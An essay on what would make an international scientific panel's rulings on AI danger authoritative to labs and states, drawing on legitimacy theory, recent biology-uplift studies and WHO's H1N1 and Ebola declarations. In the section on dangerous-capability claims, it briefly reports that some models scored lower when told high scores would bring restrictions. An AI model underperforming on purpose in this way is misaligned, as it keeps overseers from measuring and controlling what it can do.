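# What would make an international scientific judgment about AI danger authoritative to labs and states

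## What it means for a scientific ruling to have authority

An assessment body is an institution that issues findings on a technical risk for others to act on. Governments rely on such bodies for climate change, epidemics, nuclear programmes and substances that may cause cancer. A panel of 40 scientists and experts now does this work for artificial intelligence, and the UN released the panel's first report in July 2026 (UN, 2026). Such a body may soon have to say whether a particular AI system is dangerous, and both the company that built the system and the state that hosts the company may dislike the answer. The body has authority if its ruling counts as a reason to believe or act even for those who would have judged otherwise.

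Suppose a lab, meaning a company that develops the most capable AI models, is about to release a new model and says the model cannot help a novice make a pathogen. A public institute in another country disagrees. The lab ran a trial with untrained volunteers in real laboratories, and those who had the model did no better than those who had only the internet. The institute gave written virology problems to a version of the model without safety filters, and it outscored specialists. Both report their results honestly, and a third body, to which both countries belong, must now rule.

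### Findings, authority and legitimacy

A finding, such as "this model can help a novice make a pathogen", is a factual claim. A recommendation, such as "the lab should hold the model back", is about what to do, and it depends on matters where virologists have no special standing, such as how much harm a delay would do and who would bear it. A state can therefore reject the recommendation while accepting every fact behind it. Some bodies deliberately keep to the facts. For example, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives governments a survey of the research on AI risks and makes no specific policy recommendations. But the two can't always be fully separated, because a body that calls a model "dangerous" has already taken a view on how much danger is too much.

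Philosophers similarly distinguish two kinds of authority, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) calls theoretical and practical. A scientific finding needs theoretical authority, like that of a doctor whose diagnosis gives people a reason to believe something. A government that sets a speed limit claims practical authority, meaning that its directive is supposed to give people a reason to act.

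In both cases the reason comes from the source, not from the merits of what the source says. Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, give the example of a club member who has agreed to follow the rules and so has a reason to follow each one, good or bad. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that an authoritative directive replaces some of a person's other reasons instead of being weighed alongside them. Raz was writing about action, and Linda Zagzebski, whose work the philosopher Benjamin McMyler discusses, applies the idea to belief.

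This demands a lot of the lab in the invented case, whose scientists have seen their own trial data and think the data are good. If they treat the body's ruling as one more report to weigh, they may well decide to carry on. Granting the body authority means letting its ruling replace their own judgment, at least within some limited scope. The body might have authority over whether the model can do the task, but not over whether the country should accept the consequences of a delay.

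Hannah Arendt's 1950s essay *What Is Authority?* distinguishes authority from force and persuasion, which people confuse with it. A ruler who has to use coercion has already lost authority, while persuasion takes place between equals and works by argument. So an assessment body has not shown authority if a lab gives way because a government threatens to block its sales, or if the lab's staff change their minds after rerunning the analysis with the body's published data.

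A scientific body needs authority when it cannot persuade people by showing them its evidence, which is often the case with pathogens. Bengio and colleagues explain that some results are harmful to share, that publication may breach national security law or weapons treaties, and that evaluators sometimes withhold results entirely. When a body cannot show its evidence, most of its audience must decide whether to take its word.

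Whether labs and states should accept a scientific body's rulings is a question of legitimacy. A body has normative legitimacy if it deserves to have its rulings accepted, and perceived legitimacy if its audiences believe that it does. Buchanan and Keohane, who call the second kind "sociological", were writing about institutions such as the World Trade Organization, which make rules and attach consequences to breaking them. The distinction also applies to a body that only issues findings. Audiences may trust a body that one company secretly controls, or distrust a scrupulous one because of which countries founded it. Perceived legitimacy determines whether a ruling has any effect, but that effect is desirable only if the body also has normative legitimacy. A body might deserve acceptance because it decides fairly, because it knows more than its audience, or because it has been right before.

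Buchanan and Keohane also argue that legitimacy matters in practice even when self-interest or fear would secure the same support, because interests change with circumstances and threats are not always credible. A lab that accepts a body's findings because they have so far been convenient will stop accepting them once one is inconvenient.

Deference means accepting a ruling because of who made it, without checking the evidence oneself. It differs from compliance, which means doing what the ruling calls for. A state's ministers may accept a finding that a model is dangerous but still allow its release, because they expect a rival country's lab to release something similar within months. A lab may hold back a model that its scientists think is harmless because of a legal trigger, a rule made beforehand that attaches a legal consequence to a body's finding. Compliance is therefore weak evidence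 that a ruling has authority, and defiance does not prove that it lacks authority.

### What a dangerous-capability claim consists of

A dangerous-capability claim is a claim that an AI system can do something that would enable serious harm. It has five parts: the model, the task it was given, the test of its performance, the threshold it passed, and the inference from that result to harm in the world. Competent and honest people can disagree about each part, and the research on AI and biology from 2025 and 2026 provides examples.

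A ruling on a model must specify the configuration it covers, because the same model can run with or without safety filters, and with or without extra software that lets it use tools. Bengio and colleagues note reports that outsiders added such software and drew out greater hacking ability than pre-release tests had measured. In experiments, some models have also scored lower when told that a high score would bring restrictions. Test results can also be out of date by the time they are published. The largest public laboratory trial of AI help for novices ended in August 2025, and Hong, Kleinman and colleagues published it in February 2026 as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. By then, the models it tested were well behind the best available.

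Researchers nearly always test a harmless task that calls for similar skills, since nobody can lawfully ask volunteers to make a weapon. Hong and colleagues had volunteers grow human cells, assemble DNA and produce a harmless virus. The study left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory, simplified some of the steps, and did not require anyone to combine them into one continuous project. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for AI agents in biology, recommends matching test tasks to the individual steps on a path to harm, so that the combined results provide evidence about the whole path. Experts can still disagree about which steps belong on that path and which of them stops most people.

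Whether AI appears to help novices with biology can depend on the test. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices biology problems to solve on a screen, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with access to AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four problem sets that allowed a comparison. Hong and colleagues tested 153 novices in a laboratory over eight weeks. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without. The two studies used many of the same models. The lab and the institute in the invented case could each cite a different one of these studies.

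Neither result is conclusive. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, lists problems with written and on-screen tests: the questions may resemble material in the model's training data, developers may tune a model to the test, and a good score may not carry over to laboratory work. In the laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish, but only nine of the 153 participants did. They calculated that, with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so its finding of "no significant difference" is weak evidence that AI made no difference.

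OpenAI now also uses simulation. Turner (2026) reports in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* that one test of GPT-6.2 Astra measured how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model could carry out on its own, with harmless organisms standing in for dangerous ones. This kind of test doesn't measure how much the model helps a novice.

A threshold specifies how much help from AI is too much. When Hong and colleagues pooled all their tasks after the fact, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (AI makes success less likely) to 2.62. They also note that the field has no consensus on how much help counts as meaningful. The lab could call 1.4 noise, and the institute could call it a 40% increase in the number of people who succeed at something terrible. More data would narrow the range, but people would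 still have to decide where to set the threshold.

A threshold also needs a burden of proof. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make weapons. Meta did not require that certainty for a model it wanted to release openly. Its *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) acknowledges that the biological and chemical tests were not comprehensive but concludes that release was "unlikely to lead to additional risk" of the catastrophes Meta had defined. The models differed in ability, so both judgments may be right. But two developers with the same test scores can reach opposite conclusions if one must rule danger out and the other need only find it unlikely.

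The sharpest disputes are about inferring harm from test results. One long-standing reassurance is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the know-how that people acquire only by doing it, and the trial's result seemed to support this. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, reply that the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the trial's records. In the DNA assembly task, the original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having asked for the right materials, of whom only 12 succeeded, so poor hands-on skill looked like the obstacle. But the laboratory notebooks showed that only 29 people had used the right DNA pieces and the right method in their last attempt, and 12 successes out of 29 is 41%, about double the rate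 that the first count implied. Many of the others had gone wrong before the hands-on work began, often after bad advice from the AI, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes.

The reanalysis cannot show that the people who chose wrongly would have managed the bench work, and better advice on one task does not by itself produce a weapon. Bengio and colleagues list obstacles that no chatbot removes, including equipment and regulated materials. A suspicious reader could also question how independent the sources are. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that builds tests of this kind, published the pieces by Jia and Rodriguez and their colleagues, and several of its staff co-authored the on-screen study. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry consortium, helped to fund the laboratory trial and had a seat on its advisory board, though it had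 no control over the design. None of this discredits the work, but it suggests why a lab and a foreign institute might each want someone else to do the judging.

### Hazard and risk

In the invented case, the institute and the lab may partly be talking about different things. Safety engineers define a hazard as a potential source of harm, and risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity (*Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). For an AI model, hazard is the ability to cause harm, while risk also takes into account how likely and how severe the harm is, given who can access the model and what safeguards are in place. The institute tested a model without filters and found a hazard. If the lab means the product it will sell, which includes filters, its claim is about risk. Both can be right, so if a body rules on "danger" without saying which it means, at least one of them will think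 the ruling is wrong.

The gap between a model's hazard and its risk depends on its safeguards, and how well those work is also a matter of evidence. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. If a lab publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone with the skill can remove the safeguards, and most of the gap disappears. Bengio and colleagues use the term "marginal risk" for the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. A hazardous model can add very little risk if three others like it are already on sale.

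### Labs and states as audiences

The lab holds most of the evidence. It knows what went into the training data, what went wrong during development and how the model did on internal tests, and it often has stronger models that no outsider has seen. Nobody can check its work by building a copy, since training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. As Bengio and colleagues point out, a company that delays a release for more testing also risks losing customers to a less careful competitor. So the lab has the best grounds for thinking that it knows better than the assessment body, and a strong motive for thinking so whether or not it does. It can hardly defer in the strict sense, because it has already looked at the evidence and made a judgment, which the body has to ask it to set aside.

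A state is in almost the opposite position. It can ban a product, fine a company or compel it to open its files, which no scientific panel can do, but it often has to rely on others for the facts. Few states have this legal power over the labs that matter most. Bengio and colleagues cite a count in which developers in the United States produced 64.5% of the notable AI models of 2024 and developers in China produced 24.2%. Most other governments must either defer to someone else's judgment or have no view.

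Governments that host leading labs worry about each other. They increasingly see AI as a source of economic and strategic strength, and they have less reason to slow their own companies if they think other countries won't do the same. A finding against the lab in the invented case would put its home state at a disadvantage even if it were entirely true. Before accepting it, that state's officials will want to know whether the body would have tested a rival country's model as rigorously, and whether the rival would have given it access.

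## Three accounts of why an institution's ruling deserves acceptance

In the invented case, the officials who wonder whether the body would have tested a rival's model as rigorously are asking about its procedure. The lab's virologists are more likely to ask whether anyone on the panel understands the model better than they do. A minister in a third country, who can't follow the technical argument, may only want to know whether the body has been right before. Philosophers and political scientists have built a theory of legitimacy on each of these questions. Each theory offers a reason to accept an unwelcome ruling, but the theories often differ on who has reason to accept it.

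### Fair procedure

On the procedural account, a ruling earns acceptance through the fairness and openness of the way the body reached it. Buchanan and Keohane developed a detailed version for international institutions after rejecting two simpler tests. They argue that the consent of states is not enough, because many governments do not represent their people and a weak state often cannot afford to stay out. Giving everyone in the world an equal say is not feasible, because there is no global political community that could exercise it. Their alternative, the "Complex Standard", has these conditions:

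- Democratic states that respect their citizens' rights continue to consent to the institution.
- The institution does not persist in serious injustices, above all violations of the least disputed human rights.
- It provides benefits that people could not otherwise get, and no feasible alternative would do much better.
- Its conduct matches its own stated procedures and goals.
- It gives outsiders reliable and usable information for judging whether it meets these conditions.
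- Outsiders can challenge its goals and the standards by which others judge it, and it can revise both.

The standard is partly about results, since an institution that provides no benefit loses its claim to support, but Buchanan and Keohane put most weight on information. Outsiders can rarely tell whether a body is effective or follows its own rules, but they can easily tell whether it refuses to answer questions. Buchanan and Keohane compare such a body to someone selling a used car who won't let a mechanic look at it, which gives the buyer reason to assume the worst. This is awkward for a body that rules on pathogens and cannot publish its evidence. Their presumption in favour of openness is strong but rebuttable, so some secrecy could be legitimate. The body would presumably still have to explain publicly why it was withholding evidence and let an independent expert inspect that evidence.

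The standard also fits AI poorly because it counts only the consent of democratic states towards legitimacy. A body could therefore meet every condition without China's agreement, although Chinese developers produce many of the leading models. Buchanan and Keohane exclude other states' consent on the principle that a government without legitimacy of its own has none to pass on. But their standard was meant to settle whether an institution deserves support, and endorsement by democracies is unlikely to make Chinese officials defer to a body.

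In *The Power of Legitimacy Among Nations* (1990), the legal scholar Thomas Franck asked why powerful states mostly obey international rules that nobody can force on them. His answer was that a rule exerts a "pull" towards compliance when states believe it came about through the right process. He argued that the pull is stronger when the rule is clear, carries recognised marks of authority such as ceremony or long usage, treats like cases alike, and fits within the accepted rules for making rules. Buchanan and Keohane object that Franck did not clearly separate normative from perceived legitimacy. For a body that rules on AI, treating like cases alike is probably the most important of the four properties, because the states that host labs are rivals.

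The psychologist Tom Tyler studied the same question among individuals. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), he interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents and spoke to 804 of them again a year later. Their belief that the authorities were legitimate predicted whether they obeyed the law better than their fear of punishment did. People who had dealt with the police or the courts judged the authorities more by whether they had been able to put their case to someone neutral who treated them with respect than by whether they had won.

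Levi, Tyler and Saks (2012) add that governments without legitimacy have to spend more on monitoring and enforcement. An international panel can do little of either, so it depends on legitimacy more than a government does. Levi, Tyler and Saks also warn that people can accept an authority that uses its power badly. Tyler's results are only suggestive for labs, because a company with a large legal department and billions of dollars at stake is very different from a Chicago resident with a traffic ticket.

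One objection is that a fair procedure can reach a false answer. The philosopher John Rawls distinguished procedures that make any outcome fair, such as an honest lottery, from procedures meant to find an answer that is correct regardless of the process, such as a criminal trial. A dispute over a dangerous-capability claim is like a trial, because whether a model can help a novice make a pathogen does not depend on whether both sides get equal time.

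Defenders of procedure can reply that good procedures make true answers more likely. If the panel has to disclose its methods, hear the lab's criticisms and exclude members with a financial stake, it will probably make fewer mistakes. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund similarly argued that democratic decisions have authority partly because the process tends to do better than chance. This is a good reply, but it makes the value of the procedure depend on its accuracy, which someone then has to establish.

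Another reply is that people accept court judgments they think are wrong, because otherwise everyone would be the judge in their own case. That is a reason to comply with a judgment, but not to believe it. Fair procedure may therefore be enough to justify a legal trigger, but it gives the lab's scientists much less reason to change their minds about what the model can do.

### Expertise

On the expertise account, a ruling earns acceptance because those who made it know more than those asked to accept it. The most influential argument of this kind is Joseph Raz's "normal justification thesis", part of the general theory of authority in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Raz argues that the normal way to show that someone has authority over another person is to show that this person will probably comply better with the reasons that already apply to them by accepting the authority's directives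 as binding and trying to follow them than by trying to follow those reasons directly. The directives themselves don't count among the reasons, since otherwise any order could justify itself. Raz later added that getting the matter right must be more important than deciding for oneself. Assessing whether a model can help to make a pathogen clearly meets this condition, though choosing a spouse does not.

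When the ruling is a finding, the thesis amounts to a comparison of error rates. Suppose the lab's scientists are right in eight disputes out of ten and the body is right in nine. If the lab always accepts the body's answer, it will be right nine times out of ten. If it overrules the body whenever its own scientists disagree, it will be right only eight times. To do better than nine, it would have to tell which of the body's rulings were mistaken. This is why Raz thought that an authoritative ruling should replace a person's own judgment. He allowed that some mistakes are clear enough to spot without redoing the calculation, as when a sum of whole numbers comes out as a fraction. Similarly, a lab could reject a ruling about the wrong version of its model.

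The lab's scientists will reply that they know the model best. Raz accepted that authority can vary from person to person. An expert pharmacologist, in his example, may not be subject to the government's authority on the safety of drugs. The body might then have authority over a government with no virologists but not over the lab. But the test is who is more likely to be right, and that depends on more than knowledge. Raz also mentioned that an authority may be less biased than its subjects, so a panel that knows somewhat less than the lab but has no product to sell could still be the better judge. An authority may also, he said, be able to coordinate people who would defeat their own purposes by acting separately. If several labs would each hold back a risky model provided the others did too, a shared authority could help all of them do what they already have reason to do.

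The argument for replacing the lab's judgment with the body's is weaker when the lab has evidence the body never saw, because ignoring that evidence wastes information. The lab can remedy this by sharing the evidence before the body rules. A lab that refuses cannot then complain that the body knew too little, at least if it had a secure way to share the evidence.

Philosophers disagree about whether being right more often is enough for authority. In *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, Darwall (2011) argues that it is the wrong kind of reason for having authority over someone. For example, a woman might manage her money better if she did whatever her financial adviser recommended, but that doesn't give the adviser a right to command her. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz considers the related complaint that political authority requires a special bond between rulers and ruled, perhaps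 created by consent or by membership of a community. A panel of foreign scientists has no such bond with a lab. But these objections are about commands. A body that only issues findings needs to give people a reason to believe them, and being more reliable than they are provides one. If the body also recommends that the lab hold back its model, it needs another source of authority, such as the consent of the states involved or a procedure they have agreed to.

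The political scientist Peter Haas described how expertise gains influence over governments in practice. In a 1992 article, he defined an "epistemic community" as a network of professionals with recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to knowledge that matters for policy. Its members share values, beliefs about causes, standards of evidence and a policy goal. Governments turn to such networks when they face problems they do not understand, and the experts gain influence by taking posts in ministries. In an earlier study of the agreement to reduce pollution in the Mediterranean, Haas found that the countries where these experts had gained access to decision-makers became its strongest supporters.

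This account suggests that states will defer when they are uncertain and the experts agree. Experts do not yet agree on whether AI gives novices meaningful help with biology, as the conflicting studies show. Haas also defines an epistemic community as having shared values and a policy goal, so a government that doesn't share those values has some reason to be suspicious even if the community's science is excellent.

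Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and technology, turned this into a general challenge to the expertise account. If experts deserve deference on scientific questions but not on policy, somebody has to decide which questions are scientific. Jasanoff argued in 1987 that scientists protect their authority by making that decision themselves. Terms such as "risk assessment" and "peer review" help them do this, because anything given these labels looks like a matter for scientists alone. In the essay collection *States of Knowledge*, Jasanoff (2004) extends the argument, claiming that how people understand the world is closely linked to how they try to organise and control it.

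This argument applies to the disputes over AI and biology because the threshold and the burden of proof both depend on how much danger people are willing to accept. If a panel of virologists sets them and calls its choices a scientific finding, it claims more authority than its expertise supports.

One reply is that a negotiated line need not be arbitrary. Wherever the line is drawn, how many volunteers finished a laboratory task is a factual question, and some people are much better at answering it than others. *The Fifth Branch* (1990), Jasanoff's own study of scientific advisers to American regulators, found that advice was most successful politically when advisers and agencies had some room to negotiate where science ended and policy began. It did not conclude that governments should stop listening to experts. Its finding suggests that governments and labs should agree on the threshold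 and the burden of proof before the panel looks at a particular model, and that the panel should rule only on whether the evidence meets them.

### Track record

The expertise account also leaves a practical problem. A minister who knows no virology has to work out which of two disagreeing groups of virologists is more reliable. *Experts* (Goldman, 2001) calls this the "novice/2-expert problem" and considers five kinds of evidence a novice might use.

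1. **The experts' arguments.** The minister may not be able to check the claims, but can notice that one side has answered every objection while the other has left several unanswered. This is a fragile sign, since a well-coached speaker can look better informed than a good scientist.
2. **Agreement from other experts.** Additional experts count only if they are to some degree independent.
3. **Appraisals by experts on the experts,** including degrees and professional accreditation.
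4. **Interests and biases.** Goldman cites a review of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies.
5. **Past track records.**

Goldman uses probability theory to show why agreement can be worthless as evidence. Suppose one institute has called a model dangerous and a second institute now agrees. The strength of this new evidence is the probability that the second institute would agree if the model is dangerous, divided by the probability that it would agree if the model is harmless. If both probabilities are 80%, the ratio is one and the agreement adds nothing. If they are 90% and 30%, the agreement triples the odds that the model is dangerous. Even if the second institute is not a blind follower, its agreement is worthless when it is as likely to go along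 with a mistake as with a correct answer. This could easily happen if both institutes relied on the same set of written virology questions.

Evidence about bias has limits too. Goldman points out that a whole field may share a bias, for instance because its researchers exaggerate their results to attract funding, and that outsiders will find this hard to detect. Labs could accuse AI safety researchers of this, since the researchers' funding depends partly on people believing that AI is dangerous, and the researchers could make a similar accusation against the labs.

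Goldman thinks that track records may be a novice's best evidence. A novice can sometimes check an expert's past answers without sharing the expert's knowledge, because a question that only experts can answer today may be one that anyone can answer later. Few people can predict a solar eclipse, but on the day anyone in the right place can see whether the astronomers were correct. Someone who knows nothing about engines can see whether a car runs after a mechanic has repaired it. On the track-record account, a body's ruling earns acceptance because its earlier rulings turned out right in ways that its audience could check.

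Some successes are better evidence of expertise than others. Engineers who landed a spacecraft on the Moon had to choose the right series of steps from countless possibilities, so luck is not a plausible explanation. A ruling on whether a model is dangerous has only two possible answers, so a body could get several right by guessing. A new body has no record at all. As a partial solution, Goldman suggests that proven experts can train or vouch for others. An AI panel might gain some credibility by recruiting people whose judgments about earlier biological or nuclear risks had held up, though those judgments were about different technologies.

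The political scientist Fritz Scharpf applied a related idea to whole governments. His *Governing in Europe* (1999) distinguishes "input" legitimacy, which comes from decisions that reflect what the people want, from "output" legitimacy, which comes from decisions that effectively promote their welfare. The European Union had to rely mainly on output legitimacy because its citizens had a weak sense of common identity. Scharpf's test is whether people are better off, while Goldman's is whether the experts were right. A body could pass Goldman's test and fail Scharpf's if its findings were accurate but no government acted on them. A mistaken warning about one model could also do some good if it led a lab to fix real security weaknesses.

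The track-record account has a serious problem with warnings that people heed. Suppose the body rules that a model could help novices cause an epidemic, the lab withholds it, and no epidemic occurs. People can't tell from this outcome whether the ruling was true and the lab prevented the harm, or the ruling was false and there was no harm to prevent. The sociologist Robert Merton called a prediction that prevents its own fulfilment a "suicidal prophecy".

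The more people defer to a body, the harder it is for them to learn whether they should. If everyone obeys its warnings, no one finds out which were correct and which were false alarms, as they soon would if everyone ignored them. The mistakes people do see are mostly cases where the body said something was safe and it wasn't. A body that cares about its reputation therefore has a reason to issue too many warnings, and the labs burdened by them will suspect it of doing so.

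Goldman's paper offers a partial answer. The novice in its repair example compares a treated system with untreated ones, and audiences can sometimes do the same by looking at people who ignored the warning. The effort to fix the year 2000 software problem shows both the method and its weakness. Governments and companies spent heavily on repairs, and very little failed. Critics have pointed out that some countries, such as Italy, spent much less and also had few failures. Defenders reply that those countries depended less on computers and benefited from repairs that software suppliers had made elsewhere. The comparison did not settle the argument because the comparison group had received some of the treatment.

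If a warning concerns a pathogen that could spread around the world, nobody would want a comparison group of countries that ignore it, because even one could harm all the others. A body would do better to build its record on smaller claims that can be checked whether or not anyone acts on the warning. It could predict how novices using the model will perform in a supervised trial with harmless materials, or which safeguards outside testers will break and how soon. Accurate predictions would show that the body understands what models can do. They would be weaker evidence about whether those abilities would lead to catastrophe, which is where many of the disagreements lie.

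### An attempt to combine the accounts

Each account seems to capture something the others miss, so it makes sense to try to combine them. In *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002) studied why decision-makers use some scientific advice and ignore the rest. They concluded that advice must be salient (relevant to the decisions people actually face), credible (scientifically adequate) and legitimate (produced by a fair process, which includes taking account of different parties' values and concerns). *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003) presents the same framework, and according to *Volcano alert level systems*, a paper on how scientists warn of eruptions, that work drew on more than 30 case studies.

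"Legitimacy" is narrower here than in the rest of this discussion, and roughly matches the procedural account. Credibility covers the other two accounts, because audiences who can't assess the science look at who took part and whether the organisation has a record of being right. None of the three accounts covers salience. Cash and colleagues cite the Global Biodiversity Assessment, which the parties to the UN's biodiversity convention largely ignored because it did not address the questions they cared about. An AI body could make the same mistake by ruling on a model without its filters when governments wanted to know about the product on sale.

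Cash and colleagues argue that advice fails if any of the three qualities drops below a threshold, however strong the other two are. They also found that efforts to improve one can damage another. Involving officials can make the science look political, but without their help in choosing relevant questions, scientists may write a report that officials can't use. Adding scientists from more countries can improve fairness and knowledge, but it can also lead critics to say that politics determined the membership.

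Their study of groundwater in the American Great Plains shows how people can manage these tensions. In south-west Nebraska, farmers and state officials chose the questions, such as what would happen if the state capped pumping. Federal scientists built the models and had other scientists review them, while local technicians supplied measurements from wells. A local water manager and an agricultural adviser, who each answered to several of these groups, passed information between them. By the late 1990s, several districts in Texas were ready to limit pumping, but they had no such links to researchers and so lacked credible models to persuade local people.

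The framework is a useful list of ways in which advice can fail, but it is difficult to test. Cash and colleagues say that the thresholds vary between issues and over time, and that they have not found a formula for balancing the three qualities. When a threshold is unknown, one can explain any failure afterwards by saying that some quality fell below it. Cash and colleagues also define the three qualities as judgments that audiences make, so the framework is about perceived legitimacy, and a skilful body could score well on it while being wrong.

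### What each account predicts

The three accounts describe when a ruling deserves acceptance. They predict how audiences behave only if audiences tend to respond to the qualities that make a ruling deserve acceptance. On that assumption, the accounts predict different things about the history of other assessment bodies.

| Account | Who should defer | When | What would destroy deference |
|---|---|---|---|
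| Procedural | Every party that had a fair hearing, even one that knows more than the body | The body set its rules before seeing the results and applies them equally to rivals | Secret influence, unequal treatment or broken rules, even if the finding was true |
| Expertise | Anyone less likely than the body to judge the question correctly | The question is technical and the body has seen the relevant evidence | Open disagreement among specialists, or experts presenting policy choices as science |
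| Track record | Anyone who can check how earlier rulings turned out | The body has ruled on similar questions and the answers are known | A visible mistake, or a series of heeded warnings that come to look like false alarms |

The predictions differ most clearly when a body does well by one account and badly by another. On the procedural account, a body that breaks its own rules should lose deference even if it turns out to be right, and one that follows them should keep it even if it turns out to be wrong. The track-record account predicts the opposite. A government with excellent laboratories and intelligence services should defer less than others on the expertise account, but its resources should make no difference on the procedural account. On the track-record account, a new body should get little deference, however fair and well staffed it is.

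All three accounts also have to do better than the simpler explanation that governments and companies accept findings that suit them and reject those that don't. A state welcoming a finding against its rival fits every theory equally well. To distinguish between the theories, we need cases in which a government accepted a finding that went against its interests, or in which a body lost the trust of an audience whose interests had not changed.

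## The World Health Organization and the declaration of health emergencies

The World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, decides whether a disease outbreak is an international emergency. A country can lose much of its trade and tourism when WHO declares one, and WHO has sometimes done so when many of its advisers disagreed. Each declaration combines a finding that an emergency exists with advice about what to do, and governments have accepted the finding much more readily than the advice.

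### How WHO declares an emergency

The procedure comes from the International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country. States rewrote them in 2005 after the SARS epidemic, which China had at first concealed. The regulations define a "public health emergency of international concern" as an extraordinary event that poses a health risk to other states through the spread of disease and may require a coordinated international response. WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) includes the current text. The main steps are:

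1. The state where the outbreak occurs asks four questions: is it serious, is it unusual, could it spread across borders, and could it lead other countries to restrict travel or trade? If the answer to any two is yes, the state must notify WHO within 24 hours.
2. WHO can also act on reports from other sources, but it must first ask the state to verify them, and the state has 24 hours to respond. If the state then turns down WHO's offer to help assess the outbreak and the risk is large enough, WHO should tell other states what it knows.
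3. If WHO's Director-General thinks there is an emergency, the Director-General consults the state. If they still disagree after 48 hours, the process can go ahead without the state's agreement.
4. The Director-General convenes an Emergency Committee of outside experts, chosen for that outbreak from a standing roster. The affected state can present its views, and the committee gives its advice.
5. The Director-General decides, taking into account the committee's advice, the state's information, the scientific evidence and the risks to health and international traffic.
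6. The Director-General issues temporary recommendations, which expire after three months unless renewed.

The regulations describe these recommendations as "non-binding advice". A state can go further, for instance by refusing entry to travellers. The legal researcher Reza Khabook explains in Völkerrechtsblog's *A Lesson Not Learned* (2026) that such measures must rest on scientific evidence and restrict travel no more than necessary, and that the state must notify WHO within 48 hours. WHO can ask the state to reconsider, but it cannot punish a refusal.

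WHO usually advises against travel bans, partly because a government that expects other countries to close their borders as soon as it reports an outbreak has a reason to conceal it. The International Health Regulations also generally prevent WHO from passing a state's report on to other states until it has declared an emergency or confirmed that the disease is spreading internationally. The advice about borders is therefore partly a judgment about how to get governments to report outbreaks, which virologists are not especially qualified to make.

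### H1N1 influenza in 2009

WHO used this procedure for the first time when a new H1N1 influenza virus appeared in Mexico and the United States. Margaret Chan, then Director-General, declared an emergency on 25 April 2009, the day the committee first met. The lasting controversy was about a separate scale on which WHO ranked the spread of new influenza viruses from phase 1 to phase 6 (a pandemic). On 11 June, with nearly 30,000 confirmed cases in 74 countries, Chan moved the virus to phase 6.

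Several European governments had contracts with vaccine makers that came into force when WHO declared phase 6, so the declaration was worth a great deal of money to drug companies. The virus was milder than many had feared. France ordered 94 million doses and vaccinated less than a tenth of its population.

Critics accused WHO of changing the definition of a pandemic to make the declaration possible. A WHO web page had said that a pandemic involved enormous numbers of deaths and illnesses, until WHO removed the description in May 2009, during the outbreak. WHO's formal guidance defined phase 6 only by how widely a virus was spreading. WHO had begun revising that guidance well before the virus appeared, but it published the new version in the same month that it declared the emergency. The dispute was about whether a "pandemic" has to be severe as well as widespread. Nobody seriously disputed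 that the virus had spread around the world.

In June 2010, the *British Medical Journal* and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported that three scientists who helped write WHO's 2004 guidance on antiviral drugs for a pandemic had received payments from companies that made such drugs. WHO had not published these ties. It had also kept the names of the Emergency Committee's members secret, saying this would protect them from outside pressure. That month, the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe criticised WHO for lack of transparency.

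An independent committee chaired by Harvey Fineberg, then president of the US Institute of Medicine, reviewed the episode and reported in 2011. It found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced WHO's decisions, but it criticised WHO for keeping the names secret, managing conflicts of interest poorly and describing pandemics inconsistently. Because the committee had access to WHO's internal documents, the fact that it found no improper influence is real evidence that there was none. A determined sceptic could still object that Chan had appointed its members.

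The procedural account explains why the undisclosed payments did so much damage even though nobody showed that they had changed a decision. It doesn't fully explain why most of the outrage came after the virus had turned out to be mild, since the payments were years old and the contracts predated the outbreak. If millions of people had died, far fewer would have asked who had paid the advisers. WHO later began to publish the names of committee members, and in 2013 it told countries to base their responses on national risk assessments instead of its global phases.

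Even in 2009, many governments accepted WHO's finding but ignored its advice. WHO said people could not catch the virus from properly cooked pork and advised against trade restrictions, but Russia and China banned pork from affected areas, and Egypt ordered the slaughter of its pigs.

### Ebola in 2014

After complaints that it had overreacted to H1N1, WHO was criticized for waiting too long over Ebola in West Africa. Guinea reported the outbreak in March 2014. By late June, the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières was calling it out of control. Chan declared an emergency on 8 August, after more than 900 people had died. The epidemic eventually killed over 11,000.

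The Associated Press obtained internal documents showing that senior officials had discussed a declaration in early June. They worried that it could anger the affected governments, damage their economies and disrupt the pilgrimage to Mecca. A panel led by Barbara Stocking, a former head of Oxfam GB, reviewed the response in 2015 and called the delay unjustifiable. The documents suggest that the reaction of governments was a more immediate worry than the fear of another false alarm after the H1N1 controversy, which is a popular and plausible explanation for the delay. WHO had also made deep cuts to its budget for outbreaks.

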